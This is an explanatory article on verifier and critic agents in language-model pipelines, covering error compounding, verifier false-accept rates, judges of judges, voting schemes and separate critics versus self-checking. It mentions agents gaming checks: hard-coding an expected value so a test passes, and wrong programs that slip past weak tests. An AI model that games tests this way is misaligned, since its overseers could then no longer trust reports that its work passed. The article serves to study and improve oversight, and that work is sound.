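# Critic and verifier agents in language-model pipelines, and who checks the verifier

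## What is a verifier agent, and who checks it?

A verifier agent is a language model whose only job is to judge another model's work before anything else uses it. Language models make mistakes, and a mistake in an early step can spoil every later one. Developers therefore add verifiers to systems that write code, answer research questions or process documents, but verifiers also make mistakes.

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for more dependable agents, describes a loop in which the model receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, and continues until it decides that it has finished. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs the steps and determines when the work is done. In a pipeline, the output of each step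 becomes the input of the next.

The generator is the model or agent that produces a piece of work. A verifier is any component that judges whether the work is acceptable, and it can be a language model or an ordinary program. A critic is a verifier that also describes what is wrong so that the generator can revise the work.

### One task from start to finish

Afoud and Wu work through an example on paper. A user reports that a program's timestamps lose their timezone offset, which shows how far a local time is from universal time. The report comes with a test that fails on the current code.

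The generator here is a coding agent. It plans changes to two files: the serializer, which writes timestamps as text, and the parser, which reads them back. After each edit, the harness checks that the patch applies, that the file is valid code and that the tests for that file pass. Both edits pass these checks. The harness then runs the rest of the project's tests, and three fail because they rely on the old format, so the edits are correct individually but not together. The agent receives the failures as feedback, revises its plan for how the two files should exchange timestamps, and redoes only the edits that the new plan affects.

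Even if every test passes, the patch may only satisfy the test that came with the report without fixing the problem. For instance, an agent could hard-code the expected value. No test can settle whether the problem is fixed, so a model-based verifier reads the report and the patch and judges this. If the verifier accepts the patch, the harness accepts the work. If one edit fails the same check three times, the run stops with a message that identifies the edit and the check.

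### Four design choices

Some checks in this example are done by a program and others by a language model. A program check takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but Afoud and Wu warn that consistent results can still be wrong, because the check passes any work with an error its programmer did not anticipate. A language model can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as a program, such as whether the evidence supports an answer, but each check requires a model call and the model's errors are harder to predict. A program can sometimes take over a check that first needed a model. In their pilot study, the agent once returned an unfilled placeholder as its answer, and all seven program checks on answers passed it. A model caught the error, and the researchers then wrote a three-line program check for it.

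A verdict can also be binding or advisory. Much automated code review is advice, which the programmer may dismiss. A gate is a point in the pipeline that work cannot pass until a verifier accepts it. (Afoud and Wu use "gate" more narrowly, for a check made of program code.) They reserve the word "verification" for checks that meet four conditions:

- a component other than the generator gives the verdict;
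- the program that controls the loop enforces the verdict, so the generator cannot ignore it;
- each verifier inspects one level of the task, such as a single edit or the final result, so a rejection shows where the fault arose;
- retries are limited, and when they run out the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

The second condition, called authority, comes from the controlling program and does not depend on the verifier being right. A poor verifier with authority can do damage. In the pilot, a model that judged plans rejected every plan in all five runs that used it, mostly because the plan could not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan could do.

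The same pilot tested enforced checks and limited retries with a small model, which attempted five multi-step questions twice each. In a plain loop, the model answered none of them and ran until it hit a step limit or the provider's token limit. With program checks, it answered eight of ten and declined the other two. This evidence is limited because the second pass repeated the first exactly, so the result amounts to four questions out of five. The checked version also blocked repeated identical searches, which may explain much of the difference.

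When a verifier checks also matters. A verifier that sees only the final result cannot easily tell where a fault began, while one that sees only single steps can miss a fault in how they fit together. Afoud and Wu show the second problem with a question whose answer is Sebastian Cabot, the son of a navigator who explored the east coast of North America for England. The agent had to start from another man's birthplace, which it correctly identified as Guadalajara in Mexico. It then picked the wrong person as the navigator, which led it to James Cook. Every step check passed because each intermediate answer was of the expected type and appeared in a document the agent had retrieved. A check on how the steps connected would have caught the error, because one step returned a person where the next needed a region.

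A verifier can return a bare verdict or a critique. A bare verdict is enough to choose among finished candidates, but repairing one requires a critique. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested critics for coding agents. Their critic starts without the agent's conversation. It receives the task and access to the working files, runs its own checks and sends back its findings, but it cannot change the work. Such reviews raised average accuracy on both of their coding benchmarks.

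These choices can be combined freely, and a model can also inspect something other than the generator's text. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, describes Cursor, a coding tool whose agent takes a screenshot of the page it has just programmed and compares it with the request. Meiklejohn argues that turning code into another form, such as a picture or a test result, exposes errors that rereading the code would not. The claim is plausible, but it is a practitioner's judgement and not a measurement.

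### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept wrong work or reject correct work. In this made-up example, a generator produces 100 outputs, 70 of them correct, and a verifier sorts them as follows.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong output | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 6 of 30, or 0.20. The true-accept rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, here 63 of 70, or 0.90. The false-reject rate is 1 − β, here 0.10.

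Without the verifier, 30% of what the next step received would be wrong. With it, the figure is 6 of 69, or about 9%. In general, if a share *p* of the generator's outputs is correct, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

(1 − *p*)α / ((1 − *p*)α + *p*β).

The value of a verdict therefore depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. If the same verifier checks a better generator, with 90 correct outputs in 100, it accepts 81 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones. It rejects the other 17, but 9 of those are correct, so more than half of its rejections are mistaken. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. A verifier that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time on that generator's work without catching any errors.

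### Is checking easier than producing?

Arguments for adding a verifier usually start from the belief that checking work is easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many attempts but anyone can check a finished one. Checking is not always easier, though. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it.

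Checking is easy when it only requires running a test. The timezone test takes moments to run, and the harness can read the result without analyzing the patch. This is partly because somebody did the hard work beforehand by writing the test. Wei makes the general point that preparing an answer key or test suite can make checking easy, provided that the tests cover enough cases.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can check long informal arguments. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and planted errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. Experts and language models each graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical grades and 0 means no better than chance, with large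 disagreements counting for more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Agreement between the models and the experts stayed below 0.70 even when the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without those aids the best model reached 0.53.

Grading proofs is hard partly because a single slip can invalidate everything after it, so the grader has to find the slip and work out how much of the proof survives. A grader with no reference solution must also, in effect, solve the problem first, which removes the advantage that checking was supposed to have. The sample is small, and the scores may already be out of date because the models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, are no longer the strongest, though the reasons for the difficulty should last longer.

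### Earlier work

The problem of getting reliable results from unreliable parts is older than language models. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, studied networks in which every component fails with some small probability ε. In a long chain the failures accumulate until the output has no more relation to the input than a coin toss. His remedy was to run three copies of a network and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, the result is wrong with probability

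ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

where ε is now the chance that the voting component itself fails. With copies that are wrong 10% of the time and a voter that fails 1% of the time, the error drops to about 3.7%. For repeated voting to hold errors down, ε must be below one sixth, and his full construction needed much better components than that.

This improvement depends mostly on the copies failing independently. If all three always failed together, the vote would remove no errors, and the voter's own failures would raise the error rate from 10% to 10.8%. Von Neumann called it more realistic to assume that failures depend on one another.

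He also noticed that a single component delivers the final output, so the whole system cannot be more reliable than that component. He got around this by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines and reading the state of the bundle, so that no single line decided the outcome.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the chance that a solution was correct. The system returned the solution with the highest score. This helped about as much as using a model 30 times larger would have, and the paper called verification "a simpler task than generation in general".

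Cobbe and colleagues labeled the verifier's training solutions only by their final answers, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. Generating more candidate solutions improved results up to about 400 per problem, then made them worse, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. A small verifier still worked well with a large generator, so they suspected that it relied more on rough cues than on a thorough check.

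A verifier can also write criticism instead of giving a score. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique code and attach each comment to the relevant passage. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and then ranked critiques of it. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques tended to contain more of these false reports. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer false ones.

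### Checking the checker

*Grading the Graders* (2026) says, "Every judge needs a judge." A critic that reports nonexistent bugs needs checking, and whatever checks it may also be wrong.

The same difficulty affects measurement. Filling in the table of 100 outputs requires knowing which 30 are wrong. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking claims in networks of agents, points out that measuring a model judge requires correct answers to compare it with. Test suites supply only some of these answers, because tests miss bugs. A stronger judge could be used for the rest, but measuring that judge would also require correct answers.

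There are two ways to add a second verifier. In stacked verification, several verifiers judge the same work, either in sequence or in parallel. For example, two models each read a timezone patch and decide whether it is correct. In recursive verification, one verifier judges another's verdict or critique. If the first model complains that the parser still drops negative offsets, the second decides whether that is true. Meta-verification is one level of recursive verification. It checks whether the problems a verifier reported exist and justify its verdict.

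Stacking verifiers doesn't help when they all miss the same errors. If two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong outputs and both must accept, only 4% get through if their errors are independent, but 20% still get through if they miss exactly the same outputs. Error correlation is the tendency of two components to fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. A blind spot is a kind of error that a verifier, or a whole family of verifiers, almost never catches, and adding verifiers that share it doesn't remove it. Stacking also rejects more correct work. Two independent verifiers that each accept 90% of correct outputs will together accept only 81%.

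Recursive verification has a different gap. A second model that checks only the first reviewer's complaints will not find a bug the reviewer missed. It can find the bug by going back to the patch, but then it is judging the work again, which is stacking. Recursion is better suited to catching bugs the reviewer invented, though the second model may still approve a complaint because it is well argued rather than true. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the practice, concludes that such checks mostly test internal consistency, and that layers of models add little when the models share biases.

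Either way, some verifier comes last, like von Neumann's final component. *Grading the Graders* calls a chain of judges with nothing firm at the end "trust recursion". Such a chain lacks an anchor, a source of truth on which the verdict rests, such as a test run, a proof checker, a measurement or a human decision. The timezone patch may need two anchors, a test run to show that the offset survives and a maintainer to decide whether that was what the user asked for.

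## How much of the error that builds up along a pipeline can a checker remove?

A pipeline of many steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. Suppose each of *n* steps is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the final result is correct only if every step is. The pipeline then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If each step is 95% reliable, that is about 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100.

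Now suppose there is a gate after each step. The generator attempts the step, the verifier accepts or rejects the attempt, and after a rejection the generator tries again. An attempt passes the gate with probability *q* = *p*β + (1 − *p*)α, which counts both the correct and the wrong work that the verifier accepts. As the earlier formula for wrong accepted work implies, the work that passes is correct with probability

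*p*β / (*p*β + (1 − *p*)α),

and the generator needs 1/*q* attempts on average. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the formula for accepted work and puts it in a simpler form: passing the gate multiplies the odds that the work is correct by β/α.

If each step is correct 95% of the time, the odds that it is correct are 19 to 1. A verifier with α = 0.2 and β = 0.95 multiplies those odds by 4.75 for the steps it accepts, to about 90 to 1, so an accepted step is correct 98.9% of the time. A chain of 20 accepted steps is then fully correct about 80% of the time. This takes about 1.1 attempts per step, or 22 attempts instead of 20, plus the verifier's own work. The table compares this verifier with others in the same pipeline.

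| Verifier at every step | Accepted step is correct | All 20 steps are correct | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% | 1.0 |
| α = 0.80, β = 0.95 | 95.8% | 42% | 1.1 |
| α = 0.20, β = 0.50 | 97.9% | 66% | 2.1 |
| α = 0.20, β = 0.95 | 98.9% | 80% | 1.1 |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.95 | 99.7% | 95% | 1.1 |

Rejecting correct work slows the pipeline and gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer, because each rejection leads to another attempt. The verifier with β = 0.50 doubles the number of attempts. Retries are still essential, because the pipeline with the 80% success rate would reach the end only 16% of the time if it stopped at its first rejection.

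An imperfect verifier slows the build-up of errors but doesn't stop it. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong steps (α = 0.2) and 95% of correct ones (β = 0.95), the pipeline's success rate falls to 36% after about 93 steps, compared with 20 steps without it.

### When the assumptions fail

The 36% figure depends on the steps failing independently. Aksu gives limits that hold without this assumption. The pipeline's success rate is at most that of its weakest step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. For 20 unchecked steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the limits are 0% and 95%. The pipeline's success rate would be 0% if every run contained exactly one error, and 95% if all the errors fell in the same runs, perhaps because one misread instruction spoils every step. For the checked pipeline, the limits are 78% and 99%, so the assumption matters much less.

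The calculation also assumes that each retry is independent and has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Suppose instead that the generator always gets the same 5% of steps wrong, however often it tries, and the rest right. Its average is still 95%, but retries no longer help. If the verifier's verdict varies between tries, it will eventually accept each wrong answer, and the pipeline's success rate will be back at 36%, after about 1.25 attempts per step. If the verdict never varies, a rejected answer stays rejected and the run stops at its retry limit, which is safer than passing on a wrong answer but leaves the task unfinished.

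Most real steps lie between these extremes, and retries on the hard ones soon stop helping. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for a limited number of attempts, *N*. The chance of ending with a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, multiplied by the chance that accepted work is correct. Here *q* is the chance that the verifier accepts any single attempt. Suppose the generator gets a hard step right only 10% of the time, and the verifier is the same as before. Two attempts succeed 16% of the time, close to the 18% possible with a verifier that had no false accepts. Ten attempts succeed 33% of the time, compared with 63% for that verifier. Further attempts add almost nothing, because only 35% of accepted answers are correct.

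*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this ceiling in programming tasks whose tests missed some bugs. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of retries could match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10. A single value of α also hides variation between cases. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that α can be close to 1 on the errors a generator tends to make.

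The last assumption is that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyze an extreme case, tasks in which later steps cannot detect a wrong step. In other pipelines, later steps can repair some mistakes. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. They split each answer into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a model judge supported them. In chains of three agents, this hallucination score fell by about a third, from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

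Factual accuracy, however, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same chains. Later agents may have removed or blurred some true claims along with the false ones. These agents were also all answering the same question, so each could fully reconsider it. An agent that receives only a wrong intermediate value, without access to its source, has much less information for detecting the error.

### Repairing a step instead of redoing it

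Many systems don't discard rejected work. They ask the generator to fix it, which creates a new risk: a mistaken complaint can lead the generator to damage a correct step. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the compounding formula to cover this. Let *c* be the share of errors that the verifier catches and *r* the share of those that the generator then repairs. Let *f* be the share of correct steps that the verifier wrongly flags and *b* the share of those that the "repair" breaks. The reliability of a step becomes

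*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

The check helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is larger than *pfb*. When *p* is high, there are many correct steps to damage and few errors to fix, so even rare false alarms matter.

Dastidar measured these rates in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. After the generator edits a workbook, a program recalculates every formula and a small trained model compares the results with the request. If that model finds a discrepancy, the generator tries to fix it. The check caught about 20% of the faulty workbooks, and the generator repaired about 75% of those. The process did not visibly harm any correct workbook. The repairs added six successful tasks, raising the score from 89.75% to 91.25%. The complete system scored 11 points above the published result for its underlying model, so most of the improvement came from elsewhere, such as better prompts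 and tools. Dastidar acknowledges that this is a vendor's evaluation of its own product.

A 20% catch rate is far below the 80% in the worked example. If the 20-step pipeline had Leni's rates at every step and no false alarms, it would succeed 42% of the time instead of 36%. If the verifier also flagged one correct step in ten and the generator broke one in ten of those, success would fall to 34%, slightly worse than with no check. The comparison is rough because Dastidar measured whole tasks, not single steps. The errors left for this check to find also came from a strong model with good tools, so they were probably harder to spot than average.

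### A million steps without an error

A pipeline can also remove errors without judging any of the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one mistake in every 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

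MAKER treats every move as a separate task. Each call gives the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. Because no call contains the long history of the game, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. The worst case is that all the wrong answers agree with one another. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the right move then wins with probability

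1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes would get every move right only about 35% of the time, while requiring a lead of three would do so 99.9% of the time.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before the vote, namely those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. The more important effect was on moves where the first two answers were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been at most one or two such moves. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and discarding both kinds of answer removed some of the excess.

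With GPT-4.1 mini and a required lead of three votes, MAKER made every move correctly. The first three rounds of answers settled the vast majority of moves, although one move took 18 rounds for no apparent reason.

The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 99.9% accuracy per move and a target of a 95% chance of getting the whole task right, the lead is two votes for a thousand moves, three for a million and four for a billion. So the total number of calls for *s* steps grows as *s* ln *s*. This holds only if the steps are small. When one call must produce several moves, two answers count as the same vote only if they match on every move, and long matching sequences are rare. By the researchers' formula, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one, at 99% accuracy per move.

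This method uses redundancy, like von Neumann's three copies of a network. The system only counts identical answers, and no component checks whether a move is right or explains what is wrong with it. The right answer therefore has to be the most common one. A verifier can do better if it recognizes a correct answer that the generator rarely produces. It can also reduce the number of calls needed. For the tasks that Zhao and colleagues analyzed, that number grows as *n* log *n* with repeated sampling and no feedback on correctness, but only as *n* with a perfect check at each step.

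The Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. The prompt contains the strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. Each position has one correct next move, which makes answers easy to compare. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* before the full run. Errors were close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times.

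Few of these conditions hold when an agent fixes a bug. Two good patches may share little text, and the steps may be unknown in advance. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a step, voting will select that mistake. Meyerson and colleagues point out that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make errors less alike.

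### Error amplification in teams of agents

Error rates are less clear-cut for agents that work on more varied tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organizing agents and a benchmark. The six benchmarks included financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. All systems had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

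In the independent teams, agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the task, cross-checked the agents' results and combined them. Decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion among agents. The table shows the average success rate for each type of team and a measure called trace-level error amplification. The failure ratios are calculated from the success rates.

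| Organization | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent failed on 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 therefore cannot mean that unchecked teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent and that central checking cuts this to about four times.

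Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Trace-level amplification is an estimate of the extra work caused when coordination between agents fails, based on the tokens in the record of each run. The two measures can differ because a team can waste a lot of work on a mistake and still finish the task, or fail without wasting much.

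*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) also warns against using 17.2 and 4.4 as failure ratios in a probability model, and works out what such a model would give. If *n* agents each handle one part of a task and any uncorrected error spoils the whole, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. A reviewer that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers this limit to *n*(1 − *d*). For example, three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a faulty result 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. A reviewer that catches half of the errors reduces this to 14.3%, or 1.43 times.

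The success rates in the table are a better guide to how much error a checker removes than the trace-level figures are. Centralized teams did clearly better than independent ones, but they only matched the single agent and took nearly four times as many turns. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the orchestrator also planned and divided the work. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for other measures of coordination. On a separate measure of factual errors, teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

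### What each hand-off loses

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations separately, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could craft an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see both, and then used its budget on messages between them.

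Each message can also lose information, which works against whatever a checker gains. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses two rates to estimate how much is lost when agents pass findings up a hierarchy. The first comes from records of research agents. When a search returned exactly one result, the agent's next turn mentioned it 57.1% of the time, which the paper uses as the share of findings that survive one round of summarizing. The second comes from 1,012 records of multi-agent runs in which annotators had marked failures of coordination. In those runs, 93.9% of instructions from one agent to another succeeded, and the rest led to work that missed the point.

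Each added tier of agents requires one more round of summarizing and one more round of instructions, which together keep 0.571 × 0.939, or 53.6%, of the findings. Two tiers therefore deliver 53.6% of the findings a single agent would include in its answer, and three tiers deliver 28.7%.

A hierarchy doesn't make up for this by giving each agent less to read. He found that the chance an agent ever uses an item is proportional to *b* to the power −0.34, where *b* is the number of items in the agent's context. In a hierarchy, a finding competes with fewer items at a time, but it has to compete at every tier. With 100 findings and two tiers, it competes with 10 items at each tier, and the two penalties multiply to exactly the penalty for competing with 100. The hierarchy therefore doesn't reduce the loss from crowding, and it still requires the extra summary and instructions.

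The true loss per tier is probably smaller than 46%, because the first constant counts search results as lost even when the agent had no use for them, and the second counts a misunderstood instruction as a total loss. The first constant also comes from one kind of hand-off, which may not resemble a report from one agent to another, and the evidence for the second comes largely from one software framework.

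A hierarchy can still be worthwhile because it protects the agent at the top. If 2% of findings are wrong, a single agent that reads 100 of them has a 13% chance of reading no errors. An agent that reads 10 summaries has an 82% chance if each summary is also wrong only 2% of the time, which is doubtful because a summary of 10 findings can repeat an error from any of them. He also concedes that one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't ruin a task.

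These losses depend on what a checker does with the work it checks. An orchestrator that checks reports and then summarizes them adds a hand-off, and may drop correct findings along with the errors. A gate avoids this by returning only a verdict and passing the original work on unchanged.

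## Does a separate critic do better than self-checking?

The simplest verifier to add to a pipeline is the generator itself, because its context already contains the task and the work, but early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems published by Cobbe and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

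Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experiments that used the known answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on the mathematics problems when the known answers were used this way. GPT-3.5, working without them, turned more correct answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

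These models are now old, and they could only reread their own text. A coding agent can also run its code and look at the result, so self-checking is more likely to work.

### Four ways to make an agent's work get checked

Zhang and colleagues compared their separate critic with three ways of making a coding agent check itself. Their 17 designs fall into four layers:

- Initial instructions (two designs) tell the agent before it starts to run its work and inspect the output.
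- Reminders (three designs) arrive after edits and ask the agent to run what it has changed.
- Completion gates (eight designs) interrupt the agent when it tries to finish or when its time is running out. Some ask it to reread or run its work, and others tell it that the task is not complete.
- Independent review (four designs) passes the work to a separate critic and returns any objections to the agent.

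A completion gate sends one message and then lets the agent finish, so it isn't a true gate. The standard critic can also object only once, and the harness accepts the agent's revision without a second review.

Seven coding models attempted each task three times. In Terminal-Bench, models complete tasks on a command line, such as configuring a web server. In SWE-bench Verified, they fix reported bugs in real software projects. Programs grade the results of both. Without any of the designs, the models solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of design added to that average, and the total cost as a multiple of the original.

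| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Gates that ask for a check | 0.7 to 4.8 | 1.13 for the best | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.20 for the best |
| Gates that reject the work | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
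| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, the weakest critic design gained about as much as the best gate. On SWE-bench, the best critic and the best gate nearly tied, but the gate cost about 50% more. The critic was cheap partly because it was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which had a lower price per token than all but one of the coding models. More rounds of review or more critics added as much as 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench.

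The gates that reject the work serve as a control because they check nothing. They send the agent a message that an automated check found the task incomplete, whether its work is right or wrong. After one version of this message, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in about nine runs out of ten. Accuracy still rose, so some of the benefit of verification may come from making the agent work longer. The best critic beat the best of these uninformative messages by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by only 0.4 on SWE-bench.

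### One repair and two failures

In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. Its pattern found a date only if it came after the address, but the model tested the pattern and declared the task finished. The critic then tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The critic's result was passed to the model with an explanation. The model's first fix failed, but it kept debugging and eventually passed the grader. In a run without the critic, the pattern passed all 39 of the model's own tests but failed the grader.

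In another run, MiniMax-M2.5 made the same repair after a false rejection. When told that the task was incomplete, it wrote more tests and found the problem with the order. The model could find this error without a critic but had stopped looking too early.

A critic can also diagnose a bug correctly but too late for the agent to fix it. GLM-5.2 had to write a program that runs several jobs at once and lets them clean up if the user cancels them. The critic ran the program and found that the cleanup started but never finished. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent completed a repair.

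Self-checking can also damage good work. When a gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a server that published files from a code repository, the agent tested it by publishing new content. It left the test content in place and failed the task, which it had passed in a run without the gate. The critic can run tests too, but its instructions forbid it from changing the work.

### What should the critic see?

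Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the agent's changes. They also gave others the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. The trajectory shows which checks the agent ran and where it made assumptions, but it may also lead the critic to repeat the agent's mistakes.

They combined each version with two sets of instructions. A task-first critic lists requirements from the task and tests the work against them. A claim-guided critic also tries to disprove claims the agent made, such as that a feature works.

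On Terminal-Bench, critics given the trajectory gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics given only the changes. The results on SWE-bench were mixed, with gains of 6.1 and 3.9 points with the trajectory and 5.1 and 6.6 without it.

The third benchmark, VisualBench, has 18 tasks, such as building a playable game or an interactive 3D scene. Human raters compared each result with one made without the added checking. The score is the percentage of comparisons the checked version won minus the percentage it lost. Critics that saw only the changes scored 21.2 points and critics that also saw the trajectory scored 13.2, while the best self-checking design scored 2.7. Most of the critics' advantage came from one coding model, Qwen3.8-Max. With the other six models, critics averaged about 11 points without the trajectory and 4 with it.

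Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes, because adding the trajectory raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks without a consistent benefit. This is a sensible default, but the Terminal-Bench results suggest that the trajectory is sometimes worth the extra cost.

### How much of the gain comes from separation?

The coding results come from 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 SWE-bench tasks, which the researchers chose partly by how often models already solved them, so the gains on the full benchmarks could differ. Each design had only about 90 runs per model on each benchmark, so chance could easily move a single model's score by several points.

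The gains also varied widely by model. On SWE-bench, the four critic designs raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's accuracy by 13.8 to 20.7 points, but changed Qwen3.7-Max's by between −1.1 and 4.6. Excluding Kimi, the best critic design gained 4.8 points on average and the best gate gained 6.7, which puts the gate ahead of the critic. The evidence from SWE-bench is therefore firmer for the critic's lower cost than for its higher accuracy.

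The critic ran on a different model from the self-checking agent, had a fresh context, and was given much longer instructions that required a list of requirements and evidence from running the work. The experiment cannot show how much each of these differences contributed, or how a stronger or weaker critic would have done.

### Errors in a model's own text

The effect of context is easier to isolate. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The errors ranged from statements such as "1 + 1 is 3" to faulty steps in longer solutions. The study covered 14 open models that were not trained for extended reasoning. For each one, Tsui calculated

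1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On average, the recovery rate was 64.5% lower for errors in a model's own reply than for the same errors in the user's message. A model with this gap that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of them in its own reply. The 64.5% is not the share of a model's mistakes that survive self-checking.

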